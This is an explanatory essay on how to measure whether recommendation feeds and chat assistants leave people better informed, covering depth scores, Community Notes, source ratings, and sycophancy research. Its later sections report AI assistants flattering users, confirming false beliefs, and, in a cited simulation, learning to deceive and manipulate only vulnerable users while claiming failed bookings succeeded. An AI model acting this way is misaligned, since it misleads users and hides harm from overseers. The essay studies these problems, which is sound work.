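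Readers would also mind missing posts more than missing adverts, since a withheld post could be a flood warning or the news that a friend had had a baby. A service could limit the test to posts from strangers, which readers don't expect to see, but it would then learn nothing about the effect of posts from accounts they follow.

People in the comparison group, who aren't shown a post, can still learn what it says elsewhere. Suppose an article raises the share of readers who know a fact from 40% to 50%, and one in five people in the comparison group hears the same explanation from a friend who read it. The comparison group's share then rises to 42%, and the measured effect is eight points instead of ten. Posts that people pass on most would therefore seem less informative than they are.

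The company's interests may be the bigger obstacle. An advertiser wants to know if its campaign worked and will pay to find out. A platform that tested its popular posts might find that some misinform people. It would then have to either give up the engagement those posts bring or keep showing them, with a record that it knew. Outside researchers don't have that conflict, but they can't easily randomise posts or put questions in front of millions of people.

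The shortage of answers is easier to solve, because a service could test posts in groups. If it tested 1,000 articles explaining medical topics and collected 40 answers per article from readers and another 40 from non-readers, it would have 40,000 answers from each group, enough to detect an average gain of one percentage point. This would show whether such articles teach people anything on average and whether they teach more than, say, health videos. Forty answers per group are far too few to show which of the 1,000 articles taught people most, so a feed choosing between two of them would need some way of judging the articles themselves.

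## Rating the content instead of the reader

A feed can choose between two articles without testing any readers if an expert, a volunteer or a language model has already scored each one for properties that should help people learn, such as a clear explanation or a reliable source. Scoring each item once takes far less work than running a randomised test, and it works even for a post that only ten people will see. But an article's score is the same for every reader, so at best it measures what the article offers them rather than how much each of them learns.

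### Scoring videos for depth

*Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rates videos by depth, meaning how far a video develops a topic from isolated facts into a connected understanding. Its Content Depth Score has seven levels, adapted from theories of learning. The examples here are invented.

| Level | Name | What the video does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
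| 0 | Affect | Mainly entertains or stirs feelings | A cat sneezes |
| 1 | Point | Gives a fact or opinion without explaining it | "Antibiotics don't cure colds" |
| 2 | Concept | Explains a single idea | What a virus is |
| 3 | Procedure | Shows how to do something | How to take a temperature |
| 4 | Mechanism | Explains causes, conditions or how a system works | Why antibiotics kill bacteria but not viruses |
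| 5 | Judgment | Weighs evidence or rival explanations | How far to trust the trials of zinc for colds |
| 6 | Model | Builds a general rule that applies elsewhere | How to judge any claim about a cure |

Five people from computer science and psychology first scored a sample of videos independently, and their scores agreed well. They then reviewed the videos they had disagreed about most, and the researchers took the median as the reference score. Of six language models tested on the same sample, Qwen3.7-Max came closest overall, matching the reference score exactly 78% of the time. The researchers had it score about 150,000 videos from a real platform, which came with records of what 10,000 users did with them in one week. They call the resulting test collection SCOPE-Bench.

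The model rated each video from its caption, category and transcript, without the images. Padding the transcripts with meaningless text hardly changed its scores. But when the researchers changed only the category labels of 46 deep videos, to ones more typical of shallow videos, 12 of the scores moved by one or two levels.

No level requires a video to be true. A video of the accurate antibiotics article could score 4 because it explains a mechanism, and so could a video of post B that explained in detail how doctors supposedly hide the cure. A flood warning would probably score 1, although it may be what the viewer needs.

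### What 13 recommenders chose

To score a list of K recommended videos, Deng and colleagues divide each video's level by 6 and take the average:

list depth = (1/K) × Σᵢ sᵢ / 6

Here sᵢ is the level of the video in place i. This version treats each step between levels as equally valuable, although the general formula lets a platform value some steps more than others. A second version gives place i a weight of 1/log₂(i + 1), because people are more likely to see the top of a list. Suppose Ana's feed recommends these five videos:

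| Place | Video | Level | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why antibiotics don't kill viruses | 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A dance | 0 | 0.63 |
| 3 | What a virus is | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | A plumber silently replaces a tap washer | No usable text, so 0 | 0.43 |
| 5 | A joke about sneezing | 0 | 0.39 |

The plain average is 6/30, or 0.20. The weighted average is 0.28, because the deepest video comes first, and it would fall to 0.14 if the feed reversed the order. The plumber's video teaches a procedure, but the model has no text to judge it by and the formula counts it as 0. If someone watched the video and gave it a 3, the plain average would be 0.30.

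Deng and colleagues trained 13 recommenders on the platform's data and scored the top 20 videos each one chose. They also measured recall, the share of held-out videos from users' histories that appeared in the top 20. All figures in the table are out of 100.

| | Random choice | Lowest recommender | Highest recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, full data | 6.59 | 6.70 | 7.59 |
| Depth, smaller sample | 6.90 | 6.22 | 8.12 |
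| Recall, full data | 0.02 | 1.64 | 2.65 |
| Recall, smaller sample | 0.08 | 2.70 | 3.82 |

The recommenders were far better than chance at finding videos people had engaged with, but hardly different from chance on depth. A score of 6.59 is roughly what a list of 20 videos would get if two explained a mechanism and the other 18 scored 0. The best recommender on the full data added a total of about one level across the list.

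Deng and colleagues conclude that recommenders consistently prefer shallow videos, but their figures don't quite support this, since all 13 recommenders scored slightly above random choice on the full data. The lists were shallow because the available videos were shallow. The platform's own ranking may have contributed to this by affecting what creators make and which videos reach users, but this comparison can't show whether it did.

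The treatment of videos without usable text also lowers every score, including the score for random choice. About 11% of the videos in the full data had no transcript. The researchers describe the scores as lower bounds and say treating these videos differently led to the same conclusion. A larger gap is that nobody tested the viewers. The score measures opportunities to think, and the study doesn't show whether people learn more from a level 5 video than from a level 1 video.

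### Approval from both sides

Another approach, called bridging, is to ask people to rate content and look for agreement between those who usually disagree. The Ash Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking* proposes it to stop feeds from rewarding division, which is a different goal from accuracy. In Burton and colleagues' experiment, bridging did slightly worse than intelligence-based ranking on accuracy.

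The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes adding context to posts and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. In Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the system's original name, Twitter employees explain how the algorithm predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

An actual rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The first term, μ, is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms, and the algorithm uses it as the note's score.

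Nobody tells the algorithm anyone's politics. It works out the viewpoints from past ratings, by searching for the numbers that make this total as small as possible:

Σ (actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The last two terms penalise large numbers. The penalty on a note's helpfulness is five times the penalty on its slant, so the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoint wherever possible.

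Suppose the algorithm has placed left-leaning raters at −1 and right-leaning raters at +1, μ is 0.3, and nobody is unusually lenient or strict. Three notes appear under a political post, with these invented ratings:

| Note | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Share helpful | Slant (fₙ) | Score (iₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic correction | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | −0.50 | 0.20 |
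| Neutral correction | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 75% | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Correction that only the left has rated | 10 of 10 | None yet | 100% | −0.58 | 0.12 |

Only the neutral correction reaches 0.40, the score the 2022 version required to display a note. An older rule, which required at least 84% of ratings to be helpful, would have displayed the other two instead. The third note may be excellent, but people on the left might have given it the same ratings just because they liked its slant, so the algorithm scores it low until people on the right have rated it.

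The 2022 version also fitted the model twice, and between the two fits it removed raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, and they propose a version that takes rater quality into account.

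### Whether high-scoring notes are accurate

Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 15,935 Twitter users in April 2022 to test the notes' effect on beliefs. People who saw a post with a note chosen by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim than people who saw the post alone. This effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, although nearly 80% of Democrats and only about half of Republicans called the notes helpful. People's approval of the notes therefore seems to have been a poor predictor of whether the notes would influence them.

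But the survey measured persuasion, since the researchers counted a note as informative if it reduced agreement with a post that a volunteer had called misleading. A persuasive but false note under an accurate post would have counted as a success, and Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a note's accuracy.

Medical researchers directly checked the accuracy of 205 Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines for a study in *JAMA*. They judged 97% entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024). CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. The result is strong evidence for a subject with a large scientific literature, but it may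 not extend to breaking news or political claims. Mark Dredze, one of the researchers, said in PatientEngagementHIT's *Community Notes effectively targets medical misinformation on X* that they couldn't examine how the notes affected people's beliefs or actions.

Some of this accuracy comes from professional fact-checkers. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of notes in many languages, found that 12.7% of notes citing certified fact-checking organisations were rated helpful, compared with 8.1% of other notes. But Meta now relies on notes instead of outside fact-checkers, according to its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026. If fact-checkers publish less as a result, volunteers will have fewer of these sources to cite.

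AI systems also write notes now. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covers seven months in which they wrote 7.4% of all notes. Of the AI notes, 18.0% qualified for display, more than double the rate for human notes. Reporters at Columbia Journalism Review found that when raters reached a decision, they judged AI and human notes helpful about equally often. The two findings could both be right if AI notes are more likely to collect enough ratings for a decision. The reporters also found numerous AI notes that were inaccurate or lacked crucial context, so a note's chance of display doesn't measure its accuracy.

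Most posts never get a displayed note. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts on X that users had asked the chatbot Grok to verify, and only 3.3% carried one. The share was 7.0% among posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% among those it judged true. If half of all such posts are false, a post with a displayed note has about an 81% chance of being false, but a post without one still has about a 49% chance. These figures depend on Grok's verdicts, and a second AI system agreed with only about four in five of the verdicts it could check.

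X's rules also prohibit displaying a note if its writer judged the post not misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes about posts in this collection. A ranking system that used displayed notes could therefore push some false posts down, but it could not identify the accurate ones.

### When both sides are wrong

Bridging removes errors that appeal to only one side. Suppose volunteers write 1,000 notes, of which 700 are accurate, 250 contain errors that please one side, and 50 contain errors that both sides find plausible. If the algorithm displays none of the notes with one-sided errors and 60% of each other group, it shows 420 accurate notes and 30 inaccurate ones. Accurate notes make up 70% of those written and 93% of those displayed.

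Bridging can't detect the remaining errors, which are false beliefs that both sides share. Suppose a note under post B says that vitamin C, not antibiotics, will keep most people from catching colds. This is also false, but many people on both sides believe it. If eight of ten raters on each side call the note helpful, it scores about 0.50 in the earlier example, higher than the accurate correction's 0.45. If a doctor disagreed with the result often enough by rating such notes unhelpful, the 2022 version would have removed her ratings and kept those of the people who were wrong.

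Approval can also depend on how easy a claim is to refute. According to *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), raters were slightly more likely to say that a note was missing key points when the claim was harder to check, but no more likely to call the note incorrect. An accurate note on a complicated subject may fail to win approval because no short note could be complete.

Ratings can also be manipulated. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes simulations in which small groups of raters working together could influence which notes appeared. The algorithm also hid a substantial share of helpful notes in these simulations.

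### Ratings of sources

Rating the publisher once and giving all its articles the same score takes even less work. These ratings usually cover things like how often the publisher prints falsehoods, whether it corrects mistakes and whether it separates news from opinion.

Lin, Lasser and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news websites from different organisations in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023) and found that they generally correlated highly. This makes it less likely that a rating reflects one organisation's quirks, but it doesn't prove that the ratings are right, since experts who use similar criteria could make the same mistakes.

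People also agree more easily about publishers than about individual claims. In a study that Wack and Warren cite, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that people had asked an AI system to check, and agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. These posts were probably harder to judge than average, because people had doubted them enough to ask.

A source's rating does carry some information about its articles. For *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation*, people checked 3,000 health posts. Those that linked to "not credible" sources were 3.67 times as likely to contain misinformation as those that linked to "more credible" ones.

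Suppose 5% of posts linking to credible sources contain misinformation. About 18% of posts linking to other sources would then contain it, so 82% of the posts that a source rating would push down contain none. If credible sources also supply 900 of every 1,000 posts, they account for 45 misleading posts and the other sources for only 18. Filtering by source would remove the worst publishers but leave most of the misinformation. The 5% and the 900 are invented, but the problem arises whenever reputable sources supply most of the posts.

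### Measures of diversity

The ratings above apply to one item or publisher at a time. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes five measures for judging the diversity of a whole set of recommended news articles.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Calibration | The topics, style and difficulty of the recommended articles with what the reader has read before |
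| Fragmentation | The news stories recommended to different readers, with more weight on those near the top |
| Activation | The strength of emotion in the recommended articles with that in all available articles |
| Representation | The mix of opinions in the recommended articles with a target mix |
| Alternative Voices | The share of available mentions of minority groups that readers see with the same share for everyone else |

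The best value for each measure depends on what a news organisation thinks democracy needs from readers. Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe four views. On the liberal view, readers know best what they need, so recommendations should follow their interests, even trivial ones such as cat videos. On the participatory view, everyone should see the same important topics, at a level of difficulty that suits each reader. On the deliberative view, recommendations should give equal space to competing opinions, expressed calmly. On the critical view, they should favour marginalised voices and emotional writing that challenges those in power.

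The formula for Representation shows how much the choice matters:

Representation = Σₒ p(o) × ln[p(o) / q(o)]

Here p(o) is the target share of opinion o, q(o) is its share of the recommended articles, and a perfect match scores 0. Suppose 80% of the available articles about colds say antibiotics don't help and 20% say they do. The table shows how two feeds score against three targets.

| Target mix | Feed with an 80/20 mix | Feed with a 50/50 mix |
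|---|---|---|
| Participatory: 80/20, as in the available articles | 0 | 0.19 |
| Deliberative: 50/50 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Critical: 20/80, the reverse | 0.83 | 0.19 |

The better feed under the deliberative target gives half its space to a false claim, and the ideal feed under the critical target would give it 80%. Vrijenhoek and colleagues designed the measure for political opinions, where an equal hearing makes much more sense, so applying it to a factual claim is a misuse. But the formula doesn't distinguish a disputed value from a settled fact, so someone has to decide which questions it should cover.

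The researchers acknowledge that they infer readers' reactions from the content. For Activation, they assume that a strongly emotional article produces equally strong emotions in its readers, because they have no direct way to measure those emotions. They call their measures a starting point and say their validity needs more work.

### From good content to informed readers

Content ratings rest on the assumption that people who see better content end up better informed. The study of people who searched for information on thunderstorms offers some support, since the text of the pages they visited predicted their learning better than their queries did. But adding posts from reputable outlets to people's feeds for months produced no detectable gain in news knowledge.

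An article can fail to teach a reader at several stages. The table shows what happens at each stage for two accurate articles about antibiotics, with 1,000 invented readers per article.

| | Detailed article (level 5) | Short explanation (level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Didn't already know the answer | 300 | 300 |
| Also followed the explanation | 120 | 270 |
| Also believed it | 90 | 189 |

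Of the readers who can follow the detailed article, 75% believe it, compared with 70% for the short one. But the detailed article teaches fewer than half as many people, because most of those who need it can't follow it. If everyone could follow both articles, the detailed one would teach 225 people and the short one 210. Which article is better therefore depends on who is reading, but the depth score doesn't change with the audience.

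Readers' prior knowledge is the largest obstacle in this example, because seven in ten readers are like Ben. A service could calibrate for difficulty by comparing new articles with the level a person usually reads at, but that wouldn't show how much the person knows about each subject. Someone who reads difficult articles about politics may know very little about medicine.

Readers also often disbelieve accurate posts, so a feed full of them could still leave many readers unconvinced. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 articles reporting experiments, which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. Of the posts in their own collection that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true, so people asked about accurate posts roughly as often as inaccurate ones. Some people were joking or mocking the author, but the share was similar when the researchers left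 those requests out.

Even good corrections leave most beliefs unchanged. If 40 of every 100 people would agree with a misleading post, a note that reduces agreement by 26% leaves about 30 who still agree. Some of them may not have read the note, since Wojcik and colleagues counted everyone they showed one to.

Accuracy ratings are more useful for ruling out content than for choosing the best of what remains. A reader who believes a false article ends up worse informed, however well written it is, but an accurate article may teach its readers a lot or nothing.

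A service could check whether its depth scores predict learning by running a randomised group test on high-scoring and low-scoring articles about the same subjects. If the high-scoring articles raised the share of correct answers by more, the service would have a reason to use the score in its ranking. If they didn't, it would know that the score measures something else, such as how much an article resembles a lesson.

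## Approval, persuasion and accuracy in chat assistants

A chat assistant writes a new answer for each user, so nobody can rate its answers in advance, as volunteers and experts rate posts and articles. Developers can ask users to rate the answers, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for this. But users who are wrong can give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. Rewarding answers that change people's minds would remove much of the incentive to agree, but an assistant trained that way may get better at convincing people of false claims.

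### From a thumbs-up to a trained model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. The company starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

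The answers a model writes during training are new, so no user has rated them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers therefore commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would prefer. If people tend to reward agreement, the preference model can learn to reward it too.

In an invented example, Ana tells an assistant that her doctor refused to give her antibiotics for a cold, and asks whether she should go back and insist. The table shows the reward for two possible answers when predicted thumbs-up ratings make up 40% or 60% of the total.

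| Answer | Score for correctness and helpfulness | Predicted chance of a thumbs-up | Reward with 40% weight on ratings | Reward with 60% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why antibiotics wouldn't help | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Agrees that she should insist | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Training makes the accurate answer more likely with a weight of 40% and the agreeable answer more likely with a weight of 60%, although the answers and their scores are the same in both cases.

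### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

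The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes they together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Several changes could together favor an agreeable answer over an accurate one, even if none would do so alone. For example, if the accurate answer leads by 0.10 and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.04, any one change leaves the accurate answer ahead by 0.06, but all three put the agreeable answer ahead by 0.02. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report a test that removed only the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

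Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests it had to pass measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the model.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, that bias will affect the ratings both as a training reward and as a check on the result.

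OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days and had decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour wasn't acceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

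These changes address the main gap in OpenAI's checks. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and proposed giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said users would be able to choose between several default personalities. Both remedies still depend on what users like, and would work only if people came to dislike sycophancy over time or avoided it when given a choice.

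### Learning whom to manipulate

Six months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in simulation that training on user feedback could lead to worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these users when that earned better ratings. In a booking task, for example, a model could get a good rating by telling the user that a failed booking had gone through.

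In some simulations, only 2% of users responded well to manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. This strategy gains reward from the 2% without losing any from the rest.

Manipulation of vulnerable users is also hard to detect. Someone who read 30 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 55% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The average rating across all users would hardly change, and any change would be an increase. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

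The users were simulated, so the results can't tell us how often real feedback would teach a model to do this. Still, they show that a developer can't infer from a model's good behavior with most users that it treats all users alike.

### Experiments with agreeable assistants

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged that all of these posters were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

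The researchers then ran three experiments on how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of agreeable replies compared with disapproving ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

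| | First experiment (804 people) | Second experiment (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who read agreeable replies also trusted the source more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who read disapproving replies. A service that chose its assistant by ratings, trust or intended return visits would therefore have chosen the agreeable one in all three experiments.

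The live chat experiment doesn't show that participants' beliefs became less accurate, because nobody established who had been right in their real conflicts. The chatbots' responses didn't depend on who was right either. According to a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, so some participants must have heard that they had behaved badly when they hadn't.

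Both chatbots took a side, so the difference in people's confidence could come from agreement raising it or criticism lowering it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. For three weeks, participants talked every other day to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot about topics such as relationships and careers, while a control group had no chatbot.

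People who used the agreeable chatbot were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable chatbot didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict any more than a neutral conversation did. Criticism may therefore account for much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found. But they also report that people often took neutral replies as agreement, so the neutral chatbot may have been mildly agreeable.

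*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effects. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They also tended to rate themselves as better than average on traits like intelligence after talking to an agreeable chatbot.

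Rathje and colleagues attribute people's enjoyment of agreeable chatbots to validation, and their more extreme and certain views to the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts. This may explain why agreement changed certainty about politics but not about personal problems. A chatbot can select from many facts about gun control, but its only information about a user's quarrel with her sister is what the user has told it.

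### Whether people tire of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment gives little support to the idea that long-term satisfaction would correct sycophancy. The 1,364 participants rated conversations with the agreeable chatbot as more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging one, and said they were more likely to act on its advice. They also felt that it understood them better as the three weeks went on, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

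By the end, they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for those who used the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), but didn't spend less time with other people. A company that tracked only satisfaction with the chatbot would have missed the lower satisfaction with real social interactions.

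Letting users choose a chatbot's personality doesn't solve the problem either. When 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A menu of personalities would give those people the chatbot they prefer, but most of the others would probably pick the agreeable one.

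Three weeks is a short time, and these chatbots were subtler than the GPT-4o update, whose faults OpenAI recognized within days. People may object to gushing praise but still enjoy an assistant that quietly takes their side.

### True examples that mislead

An assistant can mislead someone by agreeing with them, even if everything it says is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a version of a classic puzzle. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind them. After each guess, an AI assistant gave another sequence as a clue. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

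Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned people to assistants that chose their clues in different ways.

| How the assistant chose clues | Share of people who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Took them from a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Picked sequences that contradicted the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the person, with no instructions about clues | 11.8% |
| Picked sequences that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% |
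| Followed the ordinary behaviour of GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

The assistant with no special instructions did worst, and the random list did five times as well. The uninstructed assistant also raised people's confidence about as much as the ones the researchers had told to be sycophantic. The differences among the bottom three rows are small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers told the assistant in the fourth row to give only clues that obeyed the true rule. If the rule was "even numbers", someone who guessed "goes up by two" might get 8, 10, 12, which fits both. Such clues misled people because the assistant had picked them to fit their guesses.

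Bayes' rule shows how this affects even a perfectly rational person. Suppose 1,000 people consider two rules equally likely. The narrow rule allows only even numbers that go up by two, while the true rule allows any even numbers and fits 20 times as many sequences. Half the people guess the narrow rule and half the true one, and the assistant always picks a random sequence that fits the person's guess.

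The 500 people who guessed the narrow rule all see numbers that go up by two. If they think the assistant picked a random example of the real rule, these numbers are 20 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the true one, so their confidence in the narrow rule rises from 50% to about 95%. Of the 500 who guessed the true rule, about 475 see a sequence that rules out the narrow rule. The other 25 happen to see numbers that go up by two, so they also become about 95% sure of the narrow rule.

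All 1,000 people are now more certain. But 525 of them are 95% sure of the wrong rule and 475 have ruled it out, so average confidence in it is still 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove in general that when an assistant draws its evidence from whatever the user already believes, each rational user becomes more confident, but the group makes no progress on average. If the assistant had ignored the guesses and picked random sequences that fit the true rule, about 950 people would have ruled out the wrong rule after one clue.

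The mistake is to treat the assistant's clue as independent evidence. A person who knew how the assistant chose its clues would learn nothing from a clue that fitted her guess, because she would have got one whichever rule was true.

### How users rated real conversations

Experiments can't show how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues, two of them at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values.

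Claude models classified the conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of their labels were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale. They rated the risk of distorted beliefs as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, or about 720 conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. The true figure is probably higher, since people often don't come back to tell the assistant what they came to believe.

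The most common cause was Claude agreeing with what users already thought. It invented false information much less often. In the worst cases, users who suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them asked Claude for confirmation, and Claude emphatically gave it. The users then built more elaborate theories on that confirmation.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users had adopted a false belief. But when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had written for them, the share was well below average.

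The difference probably comes from whether users had noticed the mistake. The researchers identified harmful actions partly by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who regret following an assistant's advice naturally rate it lower. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to complain. Although approval ratings can expose mistakes that users discover, they miss the false beliefs users still hold, which matter most when measuring learning.

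Users in these comparisons rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up might have been for a useful recipe at the start. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply, and users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

Biased ratings don't always produce an equally biased reward. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit the three problems, collected 32 answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing the top answer from more candidates did not much change how often the chosen answer was bad.

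The preference model therefore neither favored such answers, as users apparently did, nor discouraged them. The result fits OpenAI's account, in which sycophancy increased when ratings gained influence relative to other signals. It also suggests that limiting the influence of ratings isn't enough to make an assistant correct its users.

### Rewarding a change of mind

An assistant rewarded for changing beliefs would get little reward for telling Ana that she is right to want antibiotics, since she already thinks so. It would get more for changing her mind. But it would get the same reward for moving someone 20 points away from the truth, like Dan, as for moving someone 20 points towards it, like Cara.

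Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes assistants persuasive. In three experiments covering 707 political issues, 76,977 people talked with one of 19 language models and said how much they agreed with a statement before and after the conversation. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made.

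Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing them how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model. The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence.

The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model that produces as many relevant claims as it can may run out of accurate ones and start making mistakes, and its audience may be impressed by the number of claims without checking them. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't mean that people found false claims more convincing than true ones.

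Either way, training an assistant on belief change alone would have made it more persuasive and less accurate, even if nobody had told it to lie.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Debaters practise arguing for whichever side they are given, so being more persuasive than them isn't evidence that AI is right more often.

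### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

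This is far more accurate than the persuasive models were in the political experiments. The task was easier, because there is usually plenty of good evidence against a conspiracy theory, while many political issues have reasonable arguments on both sides. A model arguing for the truth can be persuasive without running out of accurate claims.

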